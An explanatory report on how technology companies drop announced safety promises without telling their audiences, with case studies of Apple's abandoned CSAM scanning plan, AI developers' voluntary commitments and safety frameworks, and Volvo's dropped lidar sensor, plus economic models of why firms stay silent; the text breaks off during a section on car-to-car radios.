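# How Promised Safety Features and Pledges Quietly Disappear in the Technology Industry

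## What it means for a safety promise to disappear quietly

Technology companies often announce safety measures before the measures exist. Carmakers describe driver aids planned for next year's models, social media companies describe tools that will protect teenagers, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) pledge to test their systems for dangerous abilities and publish the results. Some of these measures arrive as described, but others arrive late, arrive in a different form or never appear, and the company does not always tell the people who heard the announcement.

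A promised safeguard is a safety feature, resource, report or rule of conduct that a company has publicly said it will provide or follow. Many promised safeguards are also voluntary commitments, which are public promises to a government or the public that carry no legal penalty of their own. In an announced withdrawal, a company drops a promised safeguard and says so publicly, with or without giving reasons. Quiet abandonment means dropping the safeguard without telling the audience it was promised to.

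A safety promise can disappear quietly even if the company doesn't hide the change. When a company deletes a promise from a public web page, anyone who kept an old copy can see that it is gone. But a parent who read the promise in August and bought a phone in December has no reason to look for an old copy.

Delays and replacements can also look like abandonment from outside. In a delay, the company says the safeguard is still coming, so the promise stands, though an open-ended delay can become abandonment without any event marking the change. A company may also replace a safeguard with something better. If a carmaker drops a collision warning because the car now brakes by itself, the driver has lost nothing. A new measure counts as a replacement only if it protects the same people against the same harm, regardless of what the company calls it.

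### A test in three questions

Three questions sort most cases:

1. Did the company make a public promise that an outsider can date, specific enough that an outsider could tell if it failed?
2. Did the promised thing fail to appear when it was due, or appear and later cease to exist?
3. Did the company tell the same audience?

A company quietly abandons a safety promise when it made a commitment specific enough to check, stopped keeping it or never delivered it, and didn't announce the change. If the company did announce the change, it is an announced withdrawal, or an announced delay if the company still says it will deliver. A slogan such as "we take safety seriously" is too vague to count, because nobody could name the day on which the company stopped.

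The third question is the hardest to answer. A company may answer one reporter's email or mention the change in the notes to a software update, and readers may disagree about how much of the original audience that reaches. A single press release is enough to establish a "yes", but a "no" requires searching everywhere the company might have spoken, so any finding of silence is provisional.

Quiet abandonment takes several forms, and a single promise can pass through more than one of them:

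- *Never delivered.* A carmaker advertises a sensor as coming in a later software update, and the update never comes.
- *Delivered and later removed.* A social network ships a tool that limits messages from strangers, then leaves it out of a redesign.
- *Wording deleted.* A company takes the description of a planned feature off its website and posts no notice of the change.
- *Threshold rewritten.* An AI developer promises tighter security once a model can help a novice do something dangerous, and the next edition of its rules requires it only once the model can help an expert.
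- *Deadline passed in silence.* A company pledges to publish its safety rules by a certain summit, and the summit comes and goes with neither the rules nor an explanation.

### Apple's plan to detect child abuse images

Apple's attempt to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in its customers' photos is a good case for the test because the dates are clear and the answer to the third question changes over time.

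In August 2021 Apple published *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), a technical summary of three features "coming later this year". One would warn children about sexually explicit photos in the Messages app, and another would add guidance to Siri and to search. The third was the detection system. Before a photo went to iCloud, Apple's online storage, the phone would compute a fingerprint that stayed the same if someone slightly cropped or resized the photo. The phone would compare this with a list, supplied by child safety organisations, of fingerprints of known abuse images, and attach the encrypted result to the upload. Apple could read the results only once an account had passed a set number of matches. Its staff would then check the matches, disable the account and send a report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports.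 Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

Privacy advocates objected at once. On 3 September Apple announced that it would "take additional time over the coming months" before releasing the features, as Gurman reported in *Apple delays launch of feature that would scan for child abuse images* (2021). Apple also posted the statement announcing the delay on its child safety web page, where customers would have read the promise.

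Apple released the Messages feature in December. On 15 December the Apple news site MacRumors reported, in *Apple Removes All References to Controversial CSAM Scanning Feature* (2021), that Apple had removed every mention of the detection system from its child safety page, along with the notice of the delay. The page had included the words "coming later this year" until 10 December, according to *Apple removes CSAM references from its website* (2021), a brief from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. After the news broke, an Apple spokesperson told The Verge that the plans had not changed since September.

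Readers had to guess what the edit meant. MacRumors suspected that Apple had given up on the detection system. The technology writer John Gruber, quoted in the blog post *Apple Removes References to Controversial CSAM Scanning Feature* (2021), advised against reading much into the edit. He thought the system was still coming, because Apple probably wanted to encrypt iCloud photos in a way that would prevent it from checking them on its own servers. He was right about the encryption, which Apple offered a year later, but Apple cancelled the detection system on the same day, 7 December 2022.

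Accounts differ on whom Apple told. MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022), which describes the preceding twelve months as "a year of silence", attributes the cancellation to a statement shared with the magazine Wired. CNN asked Apple for comment and got no answer, according to its report, which KSL NewsRadio ran as *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*. Yet AppleInsider's *Apple's plan to scan iPhone photos for child abuse material is dead* says the statement went to AppleInsider "and other venues". Even TidBITS, a specialist publication that had followed the plan closely in 2021, overlooked the cancellation for nine months, as its *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) admits. TidBITS also complained that Apple had given no reason, which is a little unfair, since the statement included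 the line "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data". Apple gave its full reasoning only on 31 August 2023, in a reply to Heat Initiative, a child safety group that had demanded detection. Apple wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would give thieves new openings and that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Further Clarity on Why It Abandoned Plan to Detect CSAM* (2023).

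Apple made a promise that can be dated, and the promised system never existed. Apple told the public about the delay in September 2021. By December 2021 it had taken down both the promise and the delay notice, leaving the public with little more than a spokesperson's remark to the press. It announced the withdrawal through news outlets in December 2022. The case therefore counts as an announced withdrawal, although anyone counting abandoned promises in the summer of 2022 would probably have classed it as quiet abandonment. Apple said it was putting more into its Messages feature, but that feature does not replace the promised system, because it warns children about pictures they send or receive and does not look for known abuse images in an adult's photo library.

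Dropping the plan was defensible. In October 2021, fourteen security researchers argued against scanning on people's own devices in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues). Their central point was that only a policy decision, not a technical barrier, limited such a system to abuse images, and that governments would press to add other material. They also warned that outsiders could not easily verify what a phone was searching for, that attackers could exploit the scanner, and that knowledgeable offenders could evade it. They granted that Apple had put some of the best people in the field on the problem, but concluded that even those people had not produced a secure and trustworthy design.

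Some people, however, had wanted the system. Chloe Setter of WeProtect Global Alliance, a child protection body, had welcomed the plan in *Apple's fresh approach to child protection can be a game-changer*. In February 2026, West Virginia's attorney general sued Apple, arguing that its failure to deploy detection was a deliberate choice (MacRumors, *Apple Sued by West Virginia for Allegedly Allowing CSAM Distribution Through iCloud*, 2026). That suit will stay in state court (Douglas, *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court*, 2026). In July 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a separate suit over abuse images on iCloud, holding that no existing law requires companies to search for such images (BNN Bloomberg, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*, 2026).

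None of the researchers' objections was a reason for Apple to remove the notice of delay without saying so. If the plans really had not changed, Apple took accurate information away from its customers. If Apple was already having doubts, the groups that had counted on the system could have used the year to argue back or take their case to legislators, had they been told.

### Pledges by AI developers

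AI companies have made many of their promises in batches, which makes the first question of the test easier to answer. On 21 July 2023 the US government announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments, listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They included security testing before release, partly by independent experts, protection against theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), and public reports on what each system can and cannot do. Eight more companies joined that September. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), so a company that stops before then has dropped a promise. An Associated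 Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that the commitments left open who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

The second batch came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A safety framework is an AI developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The signatories promised to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. They also agreed that if their approaches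 changed, "organisations will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates", a duty very close to the third question of the test. A signatory that changes its approach without a public update has therefore broken this commitment, even if the change itself was justified.

The first safety framework appeared in September 2023, shortly before the Seoul summit, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. A typical framework names a capability, such as giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon, and ties it to stronger security, limits on release or a halt to development. All twelve frameworks also allow for revisions, and Anthropic's has gone through at least nine versions. Because revision is normal, an outsider has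 to check what changed and whether the company pointed it out. The frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary, since California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

A missed deadline is easier to spot than a changed rule. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of companies' safety frameworks, lists several Seoul signatories with no framework after the deadline, but the index doesn't show whether each of them explained why. IBM's entry is harder to classify. The company summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and whether that keeps the promise depends on how strictly one reads it.

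### Why a pile of cases cannot yield a rate

A count of stories like Apple's cannot show that companies quietly drop a large share of their safety promises, because it includes only the disappearances that someone noticed.

However many cases of quietly dropped promises we collect, we cannot tell how often companies drop them without knowing how many promises they made and what share of the drops outsiders noticed. Twenty known cases could come from 100 promises, if companies quietly dropped 40 and outsiders noticed half of those. They could also come from 1,000 promises, if companies dropped 25 and outsiders noticed 20 of those. The rate of quiet abandonment is 40% in the first example and 2.5% in the second.

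The same problem distorts comparisons between companies. Several news sites mainly cover Apple, and MacRumors reported the December 2021 deletion within about five days. A small maker of baby monitors gets no such coverage. If each company quietly dropped ten promises, and outsiders noticed eight of Apple's and two of the other firm's, Apple would appear to have dropped four times as many. Counts can also be too high, because someone working from deleted web pages will include safeguards that the company only moved or replaced.

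Kept promises rarely make news, so the collection also has none to compare with the dropped ones. If most of the collected cases had no deadline, it might be because promises without deadlines are easier to drop, or only because most promises have no deadline.

A cohort study avoids much of this by fixing a list of promises at the start and following each one to its outcome, kept or not. The White House and Seoul commitments suit this method because their texts and signatories were public before anyone knew who would comply. However, a cohort of formal pledges provides little information about features that an executive mentioned on stage, and single cases are often the only evidence for promises of that kind. One well-documented case can still prove that this kind of disappearance happens, and can show the order of the announcement, the delay and the deletion.

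## Why companies make promises they later drop in silence

Economists and sociologists have several explanations for why companies make promises they don't keep, and most of them apply even if the company meant what it said. Fewer explain why a company would keep quiet afterwards. Companies do so mostly because admitting that they dropped a promise would harm them.

### When keeping the promise stops paying

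Suppose a phone maker announces in spring that it will build a tool to protect children from strangers. Parents buy the phone, and critics ease off. By winter the company has already had those benefits, but it would still have to pay to build the tool. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best at the time it's made but no longer best when it has to be carried out.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why a government may later have reason to break its promises. For example, a government promises patents so that people will invent things, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it. Another example is a flood plain where the government would rather nobody lived. It can say that it won't build dams there, but people expect it to give in once there are houses to protect, so they build the houses and the government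 builds the dams. The Nobel committee's account of Kydland and Prescott's prize (2004) describes the problem as common to many policy decisions.

Their simplest version has two periods. In the first, the public makes a choice, *x*₁, such as whether to build a house. In the second, the government picks a policy, *π*₂. People make the first choice partly on the basis of what they expect the policy to be, so a government that could fix its policy in advance would count two effects on the public good, *S*. One is whatever the policy does in the second period. The other works through expectations:

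(effect of *π*₂ on *x*₁) × (effect of *x*₁ on *S*)

A government that waits until the second period to choose its policy leaves this product out, because *x*₁ has already happened. The two approaches lead to the same policy only if one of the product's factors is zero. For the phone maker, *x*₁ is the parents' decision to buy, and the product is the business that the promise brought in. The government in this model means well and considers the whole future, so a company can end up in the same position without being cynical or short-sighted.

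The theory does not fully fit safety promises. People in Kydland and Prescott's model understand how policy will change, so an unenforced promise wouldn't affect their behavior. Real audiences do respond to such promises, as child protection groups did when Apple announced its detection system. Perhaps they expect the company to protect its reputation, or perhaps they don't think about whether it will keep its word. Reputation can hold a company to a promise only if outsiders can find out that the promise wasn't kept.

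### Promises that hold off a law

Some promises are worth making because they prevent a stricter law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that campaigning for a law is expensive. If a campaign would cost consumers 5 and the law would be worth 8 to them (the numbers are illustrative), they will campaign. But if companies voluntarily do something worth 4 to consumers, the law would add only another 4, which is less than the campaign would cost, so consumers won't campaign and the companies avoid the law by taking a smaller measure.

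Maxwell and his co-authors also studied companies' actual releases of toxic chemicals. They treated growth in conservation group membership as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies cut their releases in response.

It seems to follow that companies will drop such measures when the threat of regulation recedes, but the study doesn't test that, because it measured actual reductions rather than pledges, and did so while the threat was growing. A company that has paid for a factory filter may well keep using it after the campaign ends, but testing every new AI model costs money each time, so a pledge to do so is easier to drop. If the theory extends to pledges, the White House commitments of 2023, which the companies meant to keep until regulation arrived, are most at risk when regulation looks least likely.

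*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) describes how governments may offer companies publicity and modest help for reaching environmental goals when political opposition has already ruled out a tax. Companies that sign such an agreement face little threat of a tax, so the agreement is weak from the start. That weakness explains why they do little under it, even without a later change in politics.

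Companies have audiences besides legislators. Innes and Sam (2008) list further motives for cutting pollution voluntarily, including fewer inspections, less risk of liability and a lower chance of a boycott. A company might also want its own measure to become law if complying would be more expensive for its rivals. Each motive can lapse separately. If a company made a pledge to end a boycott, it loses that reason to keep the pledge once the boycott is over, whatever is happening in the legislature.

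### Policies adopted for show

A promise can also satisfy its audience even if no one carries it out. Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a policy in public but leaves its practice unchanged. They developed the idea in the 1970s from research on schools, where official standards had little to do with what happened in the classroom. They argued that an organisation needs outsiders' approval but also has to get on with its work, and that a policy on paper can win the approval without disturbing the work.

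The best numbers on dropped promises come from share buybacks. A company announces that it will buy back its own shares, which investors usually welcome because it hands them spare cash that managers might otherwise waste. The announcement gives a number of shares but no deadline, so no one can point to a day when the company broke its word. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) followed 412 large and medium-sized American companies, which adopted 544 such plans between September 1986 and December 1990. In a typical year, a company with a plan bought 9% of the shares still available under it. On average, companies had left 57% of the shares in their earlier plans unbought.

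To find out which companies carried out their buyback plans, Westphal and Zajac scored each chief executive's power over the board, using measures such as how many directors had joined after the chief executive and whether the chief executive also chaired the board. Companies with more powerful chief executives bought back fewer of the promised shares. So did companies that shared a director with another company that had not fulfilled its own plan. The researchers attributed this to managers learning that it could be done. Companies that had earlier adopted an executive pay plan and not used it were also less likely to follow through on a buyback.

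Power alone had a small effect. Having a chief executive one standard deviation more powerful than average was associated with buying about 0.4 percentage points less a year, compared with an average of 9%. Shared directors had a larger effect. Purchases were about two points lower if the connected companies had bought none of their promised shares than if they had bought all of them. Monitoring by large professional investors did not help, as companies in which they held more of the stock tended to carry out less of their plans.

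Adopting a policy without carrying it out can also make real reform less likely. *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998), an earlier study of more than 400 companies over ten years, found that share prices could rise when a company adopted a pay plan tying executives' rewards to shareholders' interests, even if it never put the plan into effect. Adopting such a plan also made companies less likely to make other reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control. If safety promises work the same way, a promised tool that never arrives does further harm by making parents and regulators less likely to demand other protections.

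However, a company can announce a plan in good faith and still not finish it. The finance professor David Ikenberry, quoted in *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009), accepted that companies sometimes announce buybacks they never intend to make, but said that such cases are rare and that most plans have sound economic motives. The figures from the 1980s are compatible with his claim because they measure how many shares went unbought, not what managers intended when they announced the buybacks.

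Outside pressure may change the form decoupling takes. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that as demands for transparency grow, the gap between policy and practice matters less than a second gap, between means and ends. For example, a social network might ship a parental control exactly as promised without making children any safer. The company hasn't quietly abandoned its promise, but anyone who checks only whether the feature exists will miss this failure.

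### Products announced and never shipped

The computer industry uses the word vaporware for products that a company announces but doesn't have. Haan (2003), in *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence*, shows how a false announcement can be a rational strategy. Only the established company knows whether it can bring out a new version. A rival that believes the announcement may decide not to enter the market, so the company can benefit from announcing even when it has nothing to sell. In Haan's model this can hurt consumers even when the new version is real. Ofek and Turut (2013), in *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, add uncertainty about whether customers want the product, and again the company may have reason to make a false announcement to discourage a competitor.

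These mathematical models prove that lying can benefit a company, not that any particular company lied. Ordinary over-optimism can also leave a promised feature undelivered. Engineers may announce a feature before they have solved its hardest problem, then find that the work takes three times as long as they expected, and the company spends the budget on something else. Outsiders will find the two explanations hard to tell apart in a single case, but across many cases the timing should help. Over-optimistic announcements should appear wherever the engineering is difficult, while strategic lies should cluster just before a rival's launch or, for a safety feature, just before the company's executives must answer questions at a hearing.

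The strategy also depends on nobody checking. Mukherjee argues in *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media* that a false announcement hurts a company later if consumers and media are vigilant. That may be true of a games console that millions of people are waiting for, but far fewer are waiting for a setting that limits messages from strangers.

### What silence costs

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows when a company that wants to drop a promise will say so. Suppose the company loses 10 by keeping the promise and 4, in bad publicity, by admitting the withdrawal. If it stays silent, it loses nothing unless someone notices, in which case it loses 12 because the story is now about concealment too. The expected loss from silence is therefore 12 times the chance of detection. The company picks the option with the smallest expected loss, so it admits the withdrawal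 only if the chance of detection is above one in three.

| Chance of detection | Keep the promise | Admit withdrawal | Stay silent | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 4 | 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 | Silence |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | Admit |
| 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 | Admit |
| 0.4, with costlier admission | 10 | 8 | 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 | Silence |

If admitting the withdrawal costs the company 4 and being caught hiding it costs 12, the company does better to admit it once the chance of detection passes one in three (4 ÷ 12). Better monitoring can therefore make the company more honest, but it does not make it keep the promise, because admission still costs 4 and keeping the promise still costs 10. The company will keep its promise only if silence and admission are each expected to cost more than 10. A contract or a regulator might achieve that by making even an open withdrawal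 expensive.

Between the last two rows of the table, the public becomes angrier at companies that admit to dropping a promise, and the company responds by going silent. Nothing else changes. Silence would still carry the lower expected penalty if the public became equally angrier at companies caught hiding a withdrawal. The penalty for being caught would also rise by 4, to 16, making the expected penalty for silence 0.4 × 16 = 6.4, compared with 8 for admitting. This is because a company that admits faces the extra 4 for certain, while one that stays silent faces it only if caught. So critics who want to hear about withdrawals should be harder on a company that hid one than on a company that announced one.

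Stock buybacks offer a possible test, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission introduced a disclosure rule meant to end suspected abuses. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) treats the rule as a test case for disclosure in general. In the model's terms, such a rule raises the chance of detection and leaves the other costs roughly unchanged.

The model simplifies by assuming that the company knows the odds and chooses only once. In practice, a company can stay silent for a year and then admit that it dropped the promise. The model also treats the company as a single person, but the staff who made a promise and the staff who bear the burden of keeping it often want different things. Accounts from inside, such as Holden Karnofsky's of pressure at Anthropic, are useful for this reason.

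### When nobody decided anything

Sometimes a promise lapses without anyone deciding to drop it. The manager who announced a tool may leave, and the successor may never learn that anyone promised it. The company may rebuild its website and lose the page containing the promise. A feature may become pointless because the technology under it has changed. Designers may also replace a feature by folding it into a larger set of parental controls, where it still works under another name.

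In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews. They found that companies under identical pressure let practice drift from policy in different ways and for different reasons. Where local offices responded without coordination from headquarters, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes intentional and sometimes not.

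Innocent causes don't explain patterns well, however. Westphal and Zajac concede that a surprise price war, a lawsuit or an unexpected research project could stop a buyback. But they argue that such events happen more or less at random, so they shouldn't be more common in companies with powerful chief executives. Similarly, if companies dropped safety promises because they forgot them, they should drop promises that are cheap to keep about as often as expensive ones.

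If everyone at a company has forgotten a promise, the page containing it is likely to stay up, because nobody remembers to delete it. When one sentence disappears from a page that is otherwise unchanged, somebody probably remembered the promise. The motive may still be respectable, since a lawyer who finds an outdated claim on a website is right to take it down.

### Predictions that evidence could test

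- **Timing.** If time inconsistency is the main cause, companies will drop promises mostly when the large costs fall due, after the audience has already bought the product or called off its campaign. Failures spread evenly over a promise's life would count against it.
- **Political threat.** If pledges exist to hold off laws, companies will keep them while a law looks likely and weaken them after the bill dies. If Lyon is right about weak agreements, performance will be poor from the start and the bill's death will make little difference.
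- **Habit.** Companies that have let one promise lapse, or that share directors with companies that have, will drop more of the others. Simple forgetfulness predicts no link through shared directors.
- **Monitoring.** Where outsiders check more closely, announced withdrawals will rise before kept promises do. Testing this requires a cohort study, like the one researchers have made of corporate emissions targets.
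- **Backlash.** After the public punishes one company for an open withdrawal, its competitors will make more of theirs in silence. If they become more open instead, the cost model is wrong about what drives them.
- **Innocent loss.** If most disappearances are accidents, companies will usually restore the safeguard, or point to its replacement, soon after someone asks.

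## Cars: safety equipment announced and not delivered

Several of these predictions depend on timing, for which case histories are good evidence. Putting dated documents in order shows when a company made a promise, when the promise began to slip, what reason the company gave and who noticed first. The order can also rule out a cause, because a company that changed its plans in April was not reacting to a decision regulators made the following year. Case histories cannot show how common quiet abandonment is, and they are weak evidence of motive, because companies state only the reasons they are willing to give in public.

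Cars suit this method because carmakers announce equipment for named models years ahead, and anyone can check whether the finished car has it. However, an installed part can do nothing if the software that uses it hasn't been released. Announcements also mix safety with convenience. The same sensor may help a car brake for a pedestrian in the dark, which is a safety feature, and drive itself on a motorway while the owner reads, which is mainly a convenience.

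### Volvo's roof-mounted laser

In June 2021 Volvo promised that its next large electric SUV would carry lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The American company Luminar would supply it. Volvo Cars' *Next generation pure electric Volvo comes with LiDAR technology* (2021) described the sensor as standard equipment "to help save lives".

By September 2022 the car was called the EX90. Volvo Cars said that month that adding lidar to "an already safe car" could reduce accidents with severe outcomes by up to 20% and improve overall crash avoidance by up to 9%. The sensor would detect a pedestrian 250 metres away, or a tyre on a black road at 120 metres, by day or night. Another release that week, *A new era for safety* (2022), also gave the 20% figure and announced that lidar was "coming standard".

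The 20% was a forecast, since no EX90 was yet on the road. According to a footnote, Volvo took the frequencies of different accident scenarios from its own accident database. It presumably combined these with estimates of how many crashes of each kind lidar would prevent, but it didn't explain those estimates in the release. Because Volvo said "up to" 20%, it could have delivered a much smaller benefit without breaking its word. An outsider could check only the promise that every EX90 would have a working lidar.

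Volvo also promised a convenience feature, Ride Pilot, that would use the same sensor. The company said that lidar, cameras, radar and later software updates would together make autonomous driving possible, subject to approvals. If Ride Pilot never comes, only the buyers who were looking forward to it lose. The crash reduction would also have helped pedestrians and people in other cars, who bought nothing from Volvo and don't receive its mailings.

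The first delay came in May 2023, when Volvo postponed the start of production. It blamed software development and told InsideEVs that the delay had nothing to do with fitting the lidar (*Volvo EX90 Delayed To Mid-2024 Over Software Integration Issue*). A year later, with production under way, Volvo emailed buyers a link to a list of features that might be missing when their cars arrived. These ranged from a warning of crossing traffic to wireless Apple CarPlay and a light colour scheme for the screens. Full use of the lidar would come in a later update, according to Motor1's *Volvo Email to Customers*. Volvo's chief executive, Jim Rowan, said the features would arrive over the air but gave no timeframe, GoAuto reported in *Software issues on Volvo EX90 leads to missing features at delivery* (2024).

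Up to this point Volvo had been fairly open, telling people who had ordered the car about the delay before delivery. But the delay had no end date, so owners had no date after which they could call the software overdue.

#### September to November 2025

On 23 September 2025 Volvo opened orders for the 2026 EX90. Its announcement lists new safety features, including automatic emergency steering that works in the dark and a system that stops the car and calls for help if the driver stops responding. It doesn't mention lidar. That month Volvo told Luminar that its lidar would be only an option from April 2026, according to the court filings summarised in ElevenFlo's *Luminar Technologies LiDAR Pioneer Files Chapter 11*.

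The release sent readers to the EX90's web page for the full list of changes, so the omission doesn't prove that Volvo was hiding anything. But owners waiting for the lidar software would have wanted to know that Volvo was backing away from the sensor.

Autocar's *Volvo EX90 finally gains key safety systems in major upgrade* reported that extra computing power would unlock the new features "through the car's lidar sensor". Volvo's release credits the new computer and does not mention any role for the lidar. Electrek's *Volvo drops lidar for good on EX90 and ES90, pays owner compensation* later reported that the software meant to use the sensor never arrived. Autocar may have assumed that the lidar was working as Volvo had intended, and readers that month could easily have concluded that Volvo had kept its promise.

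The public learned of the change from Luminar, which disclosed it to shareholders in a regulatory filing on 31 October. Luminar had told Volvo on 3 October that it considered the change a breach of contract. Electrek's *Volvo set to ditch lidar for 2026 and Luminar is big mad* (2025) gives the April 2026 date for the EX90 and its sister model, the ES90, and reports that Volvo had postponed its decision on lidar in its next generation of cars from 2027 to 2029 at the earliest. Luminar also disclosed that it had claimed "significant damages" and suspended further commitments of the sensor to Volvo, as O'Kane (2025) reported in *Luminar is fighting with its biggest customer as bankruptcy threat looms*.

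Volvo made its own announcement about ten days to two weeks after the filing, judging by Stumpf's *Volvo Bet Big On A Lidar Company. Why Is It Backing Off?* (2025). It may have been planning one anyway, since it would have had to change its price lists before April. But the first public notice came from a supplier writing to investors, who were not the people Volvo had made its promise to. Luminar had to disclose the loss because Volvo was its largest customer, and it also had a grievance against Volvo. If Volvo had built the sensor itself, no outside company would have had either reason to disclose the change.

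Volvo ended the contract on 14 November. Four days later it confirmed that lidar would not be available at all on cars from the 2026 model year, and that it was contacting affected customers, as Ismail (2025) reported in *Volvo Has Dropped Luminar and Lidar for 2026 Models*.

#### Who broke the contract

Volvo told Ismail that the decision was "a direct result of Luminar's failure to meet its contractual obligations" and that it wanted to limit its exposure to supply problems. The notice on Volvo's support site, *EX90 and ES90 vehicles without lidar*, gave customer demand and a limited supply of sensors as the reasons for building cars without them.

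Luminar says it built a business around orders that never came. It signed its agreement with Volvo in March 2020, with an expected lifetime volume of 39,500 sensors. The estimate rose to about 673,000 in 2021 and 1.1 million in 2022, according to ElevenFlo. Luminar invested $200 million in the partnership, including $52 million for a factory in Mexico, and Volvo bought fewer than 10,000 sensors, according to heise online's *Lidar manufacturer Luminar loses Volvo as a customer, slides into insolvency*. All Global News' *Luminar's Volvo Deal and Bankruptcy* gives a second-hand account of a court declaration by Luminar's restructuring officer. In that account, Volvo cut its projected orders by 75% in early 2024 while assuring Luminar that the full 1.1 million still stood. When Volvo changed course in September 2025, it gave cost as its main reason.

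Both companies had an interest in their version, since Luminar was presenting itself to a bankruptcy court as the injured party and Volvo was explaining why it had dropped something it once said would save lives. The dates partly support Luminar, because Volvo told it in September that lidar would become optional, and Luminar notified Volvo of the breach only afterwards. If Luminar stopped committing sensors because of that dispute, the resulting shortage can help explain why Volvo removed lidar entirely in November, but not why it downgraded the sensor in September.

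Volvo still had reason to worry about its supplier. Luminar's founder had resigned in May during an ethics inquiry, and the company was losing money on its products, with $26.8 million in costs and $18.8 million in revenue so far that year, according to Stumpf. Luminar filed for bankruptcy on 15 December 2025. It sold its lidar business for $33 million, and a plan to liquidate the rest took effect on 6 April 2026, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), the law firm that advised its noteholders.

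Neither side's account of the contract explains the missing software. Volvo was already delaying the lidar functions in June 2024, more than a year before its break with Luminar, and it said the lidar did not cause the earlier production delay. Polestar, a carmaker affiliated with Volvo, never offered Luminar's sensor because its software could not process the data, heise online reported. This suggests over-optimism about a hard engineering problem more than a false promise. Volvo would have had little reason to put an expensive sensor on the roof of every car if it had never meant to deliver the functions.

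#### Compensation, and what drivers lost

In July 2026 Volvo's Norwegian branch confirmed that the company had given up developing lidar functions for the EX90 and ES90, so owners who already had the sensor would never get any use from it. Volvo will also phase out collecting lidar data from cars already on the road, according to AutoTechInsight's *Volvo pays US$1,900 to Norwegian EX90, ES90 owners over lidar drop*. The sensors had apparently been gathering data without providing any functions to owners.

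What Volvo offered depended on the country. These are the terms that Electrek reported:

| Country | Value | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | NOK 18,000 (about $1,900) | Payment for each car |
| Sweden | SEK 16,000 (about $1,600) | Price cut on affected orders still pending in November 2025 |
| Netherlands | €1,500 | Compensation to buyers |
| Canada | C$2,000 | Compensation to buyers |
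| United States | About $1,500 | Optional packages, such as charging credits or maintenance |

Although the amounts are similar, the terms differ by country. American owners get a maintenance plan or satellite radio, while Norwegian owners get money. The Swedish price cut went to buyers who could still have cancelled their orders.

Volvo maintains that its cars offer a high level of safety "with or without a lidar". Smy noted in *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes* that the EX90 also earned five stars from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, in the month that Volvo dropped the sensor. Both points may be true, but neither addresses Volvo's 2022 claim about how much lidar would add to a car that was already safe. The remaining sensors don't replace the lidar either, since by Electrek's count they are the same five radars, eight exterior cameras and 16 ultrasonic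 sensors that Volvo listed alongside it in 2022. Volvo did give existing owners a more powerful computer free of charge, and the new emergency steering may cover some of the same night-time crashes. But when Smy was writing, Volvo hadn't detailed how removing the lidar affected particular functions, so an outsider could not tell how much of the promised 20% the upgrade recovers.

The lidar functions never ran, so drivers lost no existing protection, but they did not get the protection Volvo had told them to expect. Volvo announced the withdrawal, although for several weeks in autumn 2025 it had told its supplier and not its customers.

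### Radios that would let cars warn each other

Lidar can't detect a car hidden behind a lorry or around a corner. A radio can help with both if each car broadcasts its position and speed several times a second and nearby cars use the broadcasts to calculate whether a collision is coming. But a car's radio protects its driver only against other cars that also have one. If one car in ten has the radio, both cars will have it in about one chance meeting in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). If half of all cars have it, the figure is still only one in four. A carmaker that goes first therefore pays for equipment that will do little until its competitors follow.

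Three large carmakers announced plans to equip American cars with radios that let vehicles communicate with each other. In April 2018 Toyota said it would start fitting them to its American models in 2021 and have them on most of its range by the mid-2020s. That June General Motors, which had sold one radio-equipped Cadillac saloon since 2017, promised the technology on a high-volume Cadillac crossover by 2023. In January 2019 Ford promised a newer version, based on mobile phone technology, on all its new American models from 2022.

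Toyota withdrew openly. In April 2019 it told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American airwaves, that it was pausing the plan, saying that other carmakers had not committed themselves and that it was unsure the government would keep the radio band free for cars. The press reported the letter within days. Toyota wrote to a regulator rather than to its customers, but the first cars were not due for another two years, so nobody had bought one yet.

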